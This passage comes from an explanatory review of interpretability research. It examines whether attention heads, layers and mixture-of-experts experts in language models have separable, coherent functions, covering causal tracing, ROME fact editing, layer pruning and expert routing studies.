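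The straight lines are good evidence against a switch, at least in these tasks. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because the directions' weights were tied to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere. The two accounts have different consequences for fault-finding. If a second head takes over the first one's function, the first fails the test of exclusivity. If the second is a counterweight, the two have different functions, but they fail the test of separability because an engineer can't remove one without changing what the other contributes.

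The name "backup" may also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers, which serve as backups in Wang and colleagues' sentences, sometimes move names in ordinary text even when nothing is ablated.

### An inspection of all 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues tried to describe all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, whereas most research on heads starts with a task and looks for the heads that perform it. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads, so each feature's direction consists of one slice per head. A head's score for a feature is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices, which roughly measures how much of the feature that head writes. In a layer with three heads and slices of length 6, 3 and 1, the first head would score 0.6. For each head, they took the ten features with the highest scores,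 and one researcher read the texts that activated them.

In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Eight more heads had only one or two exceptions, and four had features in exactly two groups. The other 118 were more mixed. Kissane and colleagues therefore estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, counting every head except the first 14. If we also count the eight with minor exceptions as having a single role, the figure drops to 85%.

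The researchers checked one mixed head without relying on the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10, counting from zero) suggested that it both copied digits from earlier in the text and completed web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated each head in the layer in turn. Ablating 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. It would be hard to write one description that covers both tasks and is still useful to an auditor.

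Kissane and colleagues call their 90% figure a lower bound, because ten related features are only weak evidence that a head has no other role. But the figure could also be too high, since the autoencoder might have learned misleading features, or the reader might have missed what a group had in common. All ten features of head 5.10 tracked the topic of the text, and the reader marked it as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated. The researchers acknowledge that one could just as well call it a general context head. The 90% therefore depends partly on how broad a description we count as one job. It also comes from a small model and one reader's judgement.

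The same inspection suggested that some heads are less interchangeable than they appear. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, which seemed to duplicate each other. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it required a match of at least two tokens, while head 5.5 required only one. To test this, the researchers took real examples with longer matches and changed a token so that only one still matched. The average attention that head 5.1 paid to the token predicted by induction fell from 0.55 to 0.05. For head 5.5, it was still 0.43. Two heads can therefore both be induction heads without being duplicates, and an engineer who deleted one as redundant would remove a function that the other does not fully replace.

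### Heads on one task and on all text

A researcher who studies an attention head on a single task learns only what it does on that task. Luger and colleagues took heads that earlier Anthropic research had named for particular tasks and looked at what they did on all kinds of text. They report that the heads' names rarely matched what the heads did.

The line-width head is in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. At each line break, it attends to the previous one and, with help from heads in the layer below, computes the line's length. HeadVis showed two other behaviours. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head connects the second to the first. It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples examined. The head's internal activity also fell into three separate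 clusters, which suggests that the behaviours themselves differ, not just the text.

An engineer who ablated this head to fix bad line breaks might therefore also disrupt how the model handles dates. A cleaner repair may be possible in principle. A head can write in many directions, so later components may be able to separate its three outputs, whereas a neuron writes in only one direction and other neurons have to help distinguish its meanings. Luger and colleagues suggest trying to split the line-width head into three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and checking that together they reproduce the original.

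The researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head strongly connects the year's two tokens only from 1000 to 1986. They give no reason for the cutoff, and neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed it. An auditor who tested only 1776 and 1945 would have wrongly concluded that the head also strongly connects the tokens of 1990.

The answer-selection head had a broader function than the narrow task used to study it had suggested. Earlier research had found that it picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also operated when the model was classifying the sentiment of a text or following a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it found content that the model had already marked as relevant and copied it when the model was about to use it. The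 features differed each time, but the head's weights mapped them close together, and its activity formed one continuous cloud.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one general function, though they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test against the rest. "Copies whatever is relevant" is too loose for the test of coherence, because it would be difficult to show that the head had ever failed to do it.

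The researchers only partly understood the last head, which is in the middle layers and mostly responds to places and people. In custom sentences, it picked out the item that didn't belong. For example, "Madrid" drew on the footballer Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than Modrić, who did. The researchers then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name drew more on the foreign city than on any other, compared with about 20% expected from a head with no preference. They also found in the weights that the head reverses the similarity the model represents between a country and its own cities. They call this mechanism same-set suppression.

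On real text, the pattern was much less consistent. Some of the head's strongest examples weren't about places, and others involved places in a single region with no odd one out. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" drew strongly on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had drawn on the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of "a", and the suppression head responded to that information.

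When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression would predict. The median for 51 other African countries was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so something besides the country being different must have mattered. If this attention had led to a wrong answer, it would be hard to decide whether to blame the head that drew on the "a" or the head that had put Zambia there.

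Luger and colleagues picked these heads as illustrations, and call the line-width head about as clean an example as they have found. Most heads are probably harder to describe.

### Functions spread over several heads

If one head can have several jobs, one job might also be spread over several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with the superposition of concepts in neurons. To look for it, He and colleagues trained a replacement for each attention layer in two models. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, they replaced the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000 much simpler units. Each unit writes in only one direction, and only 64 are active on any token. The researchers then calculated how much each original head contributed to each unit.

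The main text of their paper reports that about 25% of units are spread over multiple heads. The appendix counts how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of a unit. About half of the units need one head, a quarter need two, and the remaining quarter need three or more. The 25% figure matches these counts only if "multiple" means at least three. If two heads count as multiple, the share is about half.

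One unit, which completes repeated phrases containing "you", is split almost equally between two heads in the same layer. If it failed, neither head would be the obvious one to examine. But both heads perform induction, so a researcher could have guessed much of what the unit does by examining either one.

Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. In May 2026 they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. The percentages from He and colleagues also depend on whether their units are the model's true building blocks. The units share attention patterns in groups, and the researchers concede that this raises doubts about whether each can be understood on its own. Heads probably share work, but the 25% measures one decomposition of a small model.

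### Larger models and longer training

The evidence from larger models is thinner, but it doesn't suggest that heads become more specialized. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) includes a census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when it has no useful information to add, so the excess goes to "sink" tokens. The census excluded attention to these tokens and sorted the rest by the operation it served. Almost every head served a mixture of operations, and for the median head, the most common one accounted for less than a quarter of the attention. The census records where heads attend, which is weaker evidence about their function than an intervention would be.

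*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) includes interventions and covers models of up to 9 billion parameters from the EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The researchers adjusted individual heads to favour particular relations between words, and measured whether translation improved. Many heads appeared to have specific functions, but some, including one in the largest EuroLLM model, helped with different relations, translation directions and grammatical problems. The researchers call these heads general-purpose and suggest that they supply information that several tasks can use.

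A head's role can also change during training while the head stays much the same. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled characters, then a third to label that matched one of them. At first, the models used induction heads in the second layer to find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label. With more training, they came to rely on memorized labels and used the prompt only to check which labels were available.

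The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. When the researchers put the fully trained second layer into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved almost exactly as before, except for those from the very start of training. The first-layer heads had changed from drawing on the previous token to drawing on the current one. A record that said the second-layer heads look up the matching character would therefore have become false because of changes in the first layer.

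## Layers and the attempt to locate a stored fact

A layer contains many heads and a feed-forward network, so it might have a clear function even if its heads do not. The best-known attempt to find such a function is the search for where models store facts. If a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with the wrong city, an engineer would want to find the layer that stores the mistake and correct it there.

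### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is a form of activation patching that runs the same prompt through the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all of its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors for "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
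3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back the saved vector for one token at one layer. The later layers then run as usual.

The difference between the last two runs is the indirect effect of the restored vector:

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one vector restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

The researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a similar prompt, in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.401, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.4.

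Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector for the subject's last token (the "le" of "Needle") at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

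Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, so even on this account a fact doesn't have to be in a particular layer. Results reported for a single layer are also less precise than they look, because researchers often restore the feed-forward outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers together.

### Changing the fact with ROME

To test their account, Meng and colleagues changed facts in the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second half of a feed-forward network as a lookup table. The neurons' values are the key, k, and a matrix of weights, W, turns the key into an output, Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

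1. It finds the key by running the model on "Space Needle" after various short random texts and averaging the neurons' values at the subject's last token.
2. It searches for an output, v, that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains the same kind of thing.
3. It changes W so that the key produces v, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

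The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Suppose for simplicity that C has no effect, the key is (1, 0), the old output is (2, 0) and the new one is (0, 2). The edit then shifts the output for any other key by (−2, 2) times that key's first number. A key of (0, 1) keeps its old output, but a key of (0.6, 0.8), perhaps for a similar landmark, shifts by (−1.2, 1.2). Edits can therefore affect related facts.

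In almost all of 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more probable than the old one, and this held for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalized best in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, which was roughly the location identified by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

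### Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, traced each one, and tried editing each at nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75, because it achieves 0.6 of a possible 0.8.

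At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of editing it there was −0.13, and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. If it helped to edit a fact where tracing finds it, the correlation should be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's scores may have varied too little for tracing to explain much, since they averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when they edited the model to give the right answer on the same noisy input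 that tracing uses, an edit with little practical value.

Later work found tracing somewhat more useful for choosing which layers to edit. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to a Gemma 3 model succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% of the time in the last three layers. The layers chosen by tracing had a clearer lead, 75.0% to 70.9%, on a finer test of whether the edits generalized.

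*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In one, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers with weak tracing effects. These correlations compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts at the same layer, so the 0.98 does not contradict their result. Tracing may find a good region to edit in some models without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

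### Why a successful repair does not locate the fault

Editing one layer can change a model's answer even when the fact is stored in other layers, because every layer adds to the same running vector. Suppose layers 5 to 9 together add 5 to the score of "Seattle", and an engineer edits layer 20 so that it adds 8 to the score of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layers 5 to 9 still add 5 to "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME works this way, with one edited layer overriding what five or ten others have accumulated. If "Seattle" had been the error, the edit would have corrected the answer without changing the layers that produced the error.

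Other researchers have looked for the old fact after an edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that the original answer was still among the ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases. This is weak evidence, since Seattle would be a plausible guess for a landmark's location even if the model had lost the original fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained a sparse mask, which blocks a small part of the model, to undo a few edits, and the same mask recovered original answers for facts outside its training set. They argue that ROME exploits attention and suppresses the stored fact rather than replacing it.

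An edited fact can also appear at a different layer from the original. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, followed GPT-2 XL's completion of "Elon Musk was born in" by converting the running vector at each layer into a list of likely next tokens. A word associated with South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit did not simply replace the old country with a new one in the same place.

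Repairs elsewhere in a model can be just as misleading. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model. Simple edits to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the selected heads had a special role in truthfulness.

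Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each location. With these stronger edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as retraining without restricting the change to particular heads. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough to match that result. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence of where a behaviour is located. They tested heads and truthfulness rather than layers and facts, but the reasoning applies to both, because an edit shows that a location can control the output, and many locations may be able to.

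Hase and colleagues argue that tracing is still useful because it shows where a model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where an engineer should intervene to change the answer. An investigator looking for the source of an error needs to know where the model carries that information, and can't learn this from a repair.

### Stages across depth

If edits at many layers can change the same fact, layers may be partly interchangeable. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by deleting single layers or swapping the order of neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping two middle layers usually did less damage than deleting one.

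The first layer was an exception, because deleting or moving it ruined the predictions of every model tested. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial. Lad and colleagues think this layer helps turn tokens into usable vectors, so without it the later layers receive input unlike what they normally process. In some models, swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive.

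Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four broad stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Early heads draw mostly on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out meanings in context | Probes that tell a river bank from a robbed bank do best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn meanings into likely next tokens | From about halfway, neurons that promote particular tokens become common and the prediction grows more certain |
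| Residual sharpening | Remove or suppress what the prediction doesn't need | Neurons that suppress particular tokens are most common near the end |

The pattern appeared in several model families, with sizes from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The division into stages remains a hypothesis, and the measurements average over many tokens, which could hide different patterns for particular kinds of text. The stages describe groups of layers and don't identify separate functions for individual layers, such as layers 14 and 15.

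Models tolerate missing layers better on some tasks than on others. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then retrained the reduced models on answers from the intact versions. Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out an answer, such as mathematics and code.

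Part of the reason may be that small errors accumulate. A damaged model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get 20 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the damage also appeared in sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the researchers checked only the first token of the answer. Average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining brought it back to only 51.1%.

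Removing a single layer sometimes had almost no effect, but removing certain layers caused sharp drops in mathematics or coding performance. These layers were at different depths in different models. The models could mostly still summarize text. A layer that seems redundant on ordinary text may therefore be necessary for arithmetic.

### Layers and the five tests

As with heads, the test of an answerable party doesn't help to choose between layers. On coherence, the stages are too broad to help much in finding faults, because it would be hard to show that a particular layer had failed to "work out meanings in context". A specific effect from removing a layer isn't enough to justify a narrower label, because the removal also changes the input to every later layer. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layer 23 from a Qwen model sharply increased errors in matching parentheses, but this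 doesn't show that layer 23 tracks parentheses, or that it does nothing else.

A layer is also a coarse unit because the heads inside it differ widely. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, measured how much each head directly added to the score of the right answer when a model had to find a detail in a long text. Within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many were nearly inactive. The outputs of successive layers, by contrast, changed smoothly with depth, with no clear boundaries between kinds of layer. The study measured only direct effects on one task, so the nearly inactive heads may contribute indirectly or matter for other tasks.

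Tan and colleagues then used these differences to build a model that needs less computation. They kept full attention only in the heads that mattered most for retrieval and gave the rest a form of attention whose computation grows more slowly with the length of the text. With seven heads replaced for every one kept, the model handled long texts about as well as a version with three layers replaced for every one kept. Choosing by head therefore let them replace more of the full attention than choosing by layer.

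Layers also do poorly on exclusivity, at least in the middle of a model, where neighbouring layers can often compensate for a missing one. The first layer and the layers whose removal ruins arithmetic do much better, though the damage to arithmetic doesn't show that any of those layers does arithmetic alone.

The broad stages are fairly stable across models, but the layer where a fact appears to be stored can change with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. They chose these prompts by hand, so the example doesn't show how often the layer changes. Further training can also change it. *Moir* (2026) reports that the layer with the strongest average tracing effect in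 a Qwen3 model shifted from 8 to 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

Even the kind of component most involved in recalling a fact can differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models matched the original account, with strong effects in early feed-forward networks, but in Qwen-based models the strongest effects were in early attention. Severing individual attention layers barely reduced those effects. The researchers argued that this had not blocked attention sufficiently, and switching off the attention outputs of five consecutive layers at once supported the attention result. An auditor could not safely assume that findings about factual recall in GPT and LLaMA models apply to Qwen-based models, or the reverse.

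Separability depends on the layer and on what the model is for. Engineers might remove a middle layer from a model that only sorts documents, but they would need to test much more carefully before doing the same to a model that does calculations. Small edits are also risky. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to change China's location to Antarctica in GPT-2 XL, that single edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, about 50-fold.

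## Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Experts look like better candidates for units of responsibility than heads or layers. The router selects only a few experts for each token, so an engineer investigating a wrong answer about contract law can list the experts that ran and rule out the rest. If one of those experts specialized in law, the engineer might not need to look any further.

The name "mixture of experts" suggests that each expert might be a unit of responsibility. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the design to "Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts", a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs and three co-authors that proposed activating different specialized subnetworks for different inputs. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) dates the modern version to 2017. The designers of that version wanted to run very large networks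 with less computation, though other researchers hoped that specialization would also make the networks easier to interpret.

Early reports disagreed about whether experts specialize by topic. Mixtral's developers, who released the model in December 2023, measured what share of each expert's input came from different sources, such as scientific papers and code. They saw no obvious pattern by topic and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. OLMoE, an open research model from 2024, has 16 layers, each with 64 experts, and uses eight experts per layer for each token. Its developers reported that text from different fields activated markedly different sets of experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that Mixtral is an exception because its experts probably began as copies of one trained network.

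Comparing broad sources such as code and novels can't show whether an expert responds to subject or punctuation, because the sources differ in both. An expert that mostly runs on code might be responding only to brackets and semicolons.

### Load balancing

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others get too little training to be useful. Developers usually prevent this with load balancing, which adds a penalty for uneven use during training. A simplified version from Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick is

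penalty = Σ (sᵢ − 1/E)²

where E is the number of experts and sᵢ is the average share of the router's weight that expert i receives across a batch, the set of texts processed together in one training step.

Suppose a layer has four experts, and the router sends law to one, medicine to another, code to a third and poetry to the fourth. If a batch contains equal amounts of all four subjects, every expert's share is 0.25 and the penalty is 0. If a batch contains only law, the law expert's share is 1 and the others' shares are 0, so the penalty is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The router can lower this penalty only by sending some of the legal tokens to the other experts.

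Lasy and colleagues argue that small batches therefore push models towards experts with mixed workloads. The argument depends on how much text the penalty covers at a time. OLMoE's batches held about 4 million tokens, enough to include many subjects, but some training systems calculate the penalty separately on small portions of a batch. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite experiments in which models trained that way used the same experts for every topic.

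They also explain this mathematically. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a part shared by every token in the batch and a part of its own. The router's scores are weighted sums of the vector's entries, so the shared part adds a fixed amount to each expert's score. If it adds more to one expert's score than to the others', that expert receives too many tokens. The penalty is lowest when the shared part adds the same amount to every score, but then the shared part no longer affects which experts the router selects. In a batch of legal texts, the shared part might be whatever marks the text as legal, and the router would learn to select experts without using it.

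The researchers found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with such a penalty, but not in two models trained without one. The comparison is only suggestive because at least one of those two models also used a different training algorithm, and the researchers did not train their own models to test the explanation. Still, ordinary training does not directly reward the router for sending each subject to a single expert, although developers can design training to make experts separable.

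### Evidence for narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are nevertheless coherent. They first trained probes to detect 58 concepts from neurons in 12 models, including dense models, which have a single feed-forward network in each layer. The concepts included verbs, function calls in code, and fractions in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Each probe used between 1 and 64 neurons. In the mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often did nearly as well as many, while the dense models usually needed more. OLMoE also did better than a dense model from the same family that used seven times as many parameters per token. In models that ran a smaller share of their experts on each token, individual neurons corresponded more closely to single concepts.

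The experimental design somewhat favours mixture-of-experts models, because the researchers kept the best result for each concept from any expert in any layer, and tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. The result shows that a model has a clean neuron for a concept somewhere, but it doesn't show what the other neurons in the same expert do.

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. They ran 2 million tokens of varied text through each model in passages of 32 tokens and, for each expert, collected the 40 passages in which it contributed most to the residual stream. A language model read 20 of these passages, along with the tokens the expert promoted most, and wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. Another model received the label, ten of the remaining passages, and ten passages from other experts in the same layer, and judged which passages fitted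 the label.

The researchers scored these judgements with F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted passages that were right) with recall (the share of right passages that the scorer accepted). For example, accepting nine of the ten right passages and two of the ten wrong ones gives a precision of 9/11, a recall of 9/10 and an F1 of 0.86. Across hundreds of experts in three models, most labels scored above 0.8. A scorer that accepted every passage would get 0.67, so the labels were informative, though by a smaller margin than a score of 0.8 suggests.

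Herbst and colleagues checked whether the labels predicted what experts did to the output, using what they call a trigger-target test on 30 experts in OLMoE. A language model wrote 20 test cases for each expert from the expert's label alone. Each case had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target's score.

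In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. However, OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, and the others contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution ranks in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, which are a more informative comparison, the router did not select the labelled expert in 80% of cases. The labels therefore help to predict when an expert will run. The test relies on direct logit attribution, which doesn't show what would happen if the expert were missing, although Herbst and colleagues describe the test as causal.

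### The expert that closes LaTeX brackets

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects or particular words. One expert in OLMoE promotes continuations of chemical names after pieces such as "amine", and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to lists of Iranian provinces and counties. Their clearest example is expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE, which promotes the closing brackets of LaTeX expressions and whose label received a perfect score of 1.0.

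They also compared each expert with the average for its layer. They sorted the model's vocabulary into groups of related tokens, then measured how far the expert's mix of groups differed from the average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. They did this for the tokens the expert received and for the tokens it promoted. The LaTeX expert's scores were as follows:

| Number of token groups | Difference in tokens received | Difference in tokens promoted |
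|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 |
| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 |

The expert receives almost the same mix of tokens as the rest of the layer, but promotes a distinctive set. Herbst and colleagues take the sharp rise in the last column as a sign of a narrow task, since closing brackets aren't a broad subject. But finer groups tend to score higher anyway, because differences within a broad group can cancel out, so the rise alone is weak evidence. The low scores in the middle column matter more for finding faults, because they mean that an engineer who saw that the router had selected this expert could not infer that the text contained LaTeX.

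Another OLMoE expert shows the same contrast. It is labeled as predicting the rules and statistics of role-playing games, and it promotes words such as "raid" and "spell". But it mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into".

### RouterInterp and mixed workloads

Lasy and colleagues distinguish two meanings of specialization. Under domain specialization, an expert handles related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, while under superposed specialization it handles several unrelated ones. Many topics have to share an expert in both cases, because text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts.

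Load balancing is one reason to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. Another proposed reason is that, as with concepts in superposition, unrelated topics should interfere with each other less within an expert than related ones, which often appear in the same text.

To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the vectors in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE into features. For each expert, they estimated how much removing each feature would lower the expert's chance of being selected, and kept the 20 features that best distinguished the tokens it received. They labelled each feature and sorted the labels by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. Random features would occupy about 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 clusters. Each expert's features occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8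 in OLMoE.

Experts therefore have a loose theme. One responded both to instructions for preparing C++ programs and to text about herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components. These figures come only from the deepest layer the researchers tested in each model. A prediction of exactly one cluster is also strict, because a single subject such as medicine could reasonably span several of the 50. An expert that performs one operation, such as closing brackets, on many kinds of text would also have features in many clusters despite its narrow function. The result is good evidence that experts don't specialize in a single subject, but weaker evidence that they don't specialize in a single task.

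The researchers also repeated the Mixtral developers' comparison on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. A few experts received a much higher proportion of code or scientific papers than the text contained, but most received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the text.

Lasy and colleagues then tested labels on ordinary text. The scorer was given 15 passages in which the router had selected the expert and 85 in which it had not, with the relevant tokens highlighted. Labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method scored an average of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Labels built from the features that predicted routing scored 0.49 and 0.60, respectively.

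These scores are not directly comparable with the original 0.8. A scorer that accepts every passage gets 0.67 when half the passages are right, but only 0.26 when 15% are. Lasy and colleagues also used stricter instructions for accepting a match. But the low scores were partly due to the labels. On OLMoE, 19% of the labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero.

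Herbst and colleagues had seen similar failures. The labelling model described one expert as completing common abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages it was shown. The expert also completed "Answers" after "An", "jungle" after "j", and web addresses. A broader label about completing words and strings from their first characters might have fitted better, so the expert's function may have been coherent even though its label was wrong.

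### Experts that serve every subject

If experts divided text by subject, questions about law and biology would use different ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) on OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine groups and averaged the router's weights within each group. From the experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the groups, they kept those with the best combinations of high average rank and steady rank. They call these experts a standing committee.

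The committees reported for early, middle and late layers had two to five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the router's weight. The committees in OLMoE received 30–44%. The researchers also compared the most-used experts for each pair of subject groups, dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one set. Two sets of eight with seven in common would score 7/9, or 0.78. The average in all three models was about 0.87, so very different subjects mostly used the same leading experts.

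By default, though, the researchers recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. If the questions end in the same way, as multiple-choice prompts often do, some of the overlap may come from the format. Experts that handled legal terms earlier in the question would also be missing from the record. In the researchers' own case study, words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated committee members, while technical terms activated many different experts depending on context. This suggests that an expert used for every subject may still have a narrow function, such as handling the form of a question.

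Expert 17 is in the committee in OLMoE's last layer. It may be the same expert as Herbst and colleagues' LaTeX expert, if both studies used the same version of the model and numbered its experts the same way. That would be consistent with it receiving all kinds of tokens.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain both shared and separate routing through the vectors that the router receives. Because the router only computes weighted sums, small differences between two vectors can produce only small differences in their scores:

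difference in scores ≤ c × difference in vectors

Here c depends on the router's weights. Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores and usually the same experts, but tokens with different vectors can also get the same experts. For example, a router that used only the first number in a vector would treat (1, 0) and (1, 5) identically. The researchers confirmed this pattern in five models.

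This explains how routing works but doesn't show that experts lack specialties. If legal texts have similar vectors, a router can send them to the same experts. The researchers did find that ordinary web text and mathematical text had different vectors and were sent to different experts, as earlier reports had suggested. But they found that similarity inside a model often doesn't match a person's idea of similarity.

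In one experiment, researchers ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of the most-used experts, about the same as one model's solutions to different problems. The way a solution was written apparently affected routing about as much as the problem it solved. An engineer who compared expert use on a right and a wrong answer to the same question might therefore find many differences unrelated to the mistake.

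### Subject-specific neurons inside mixed experts

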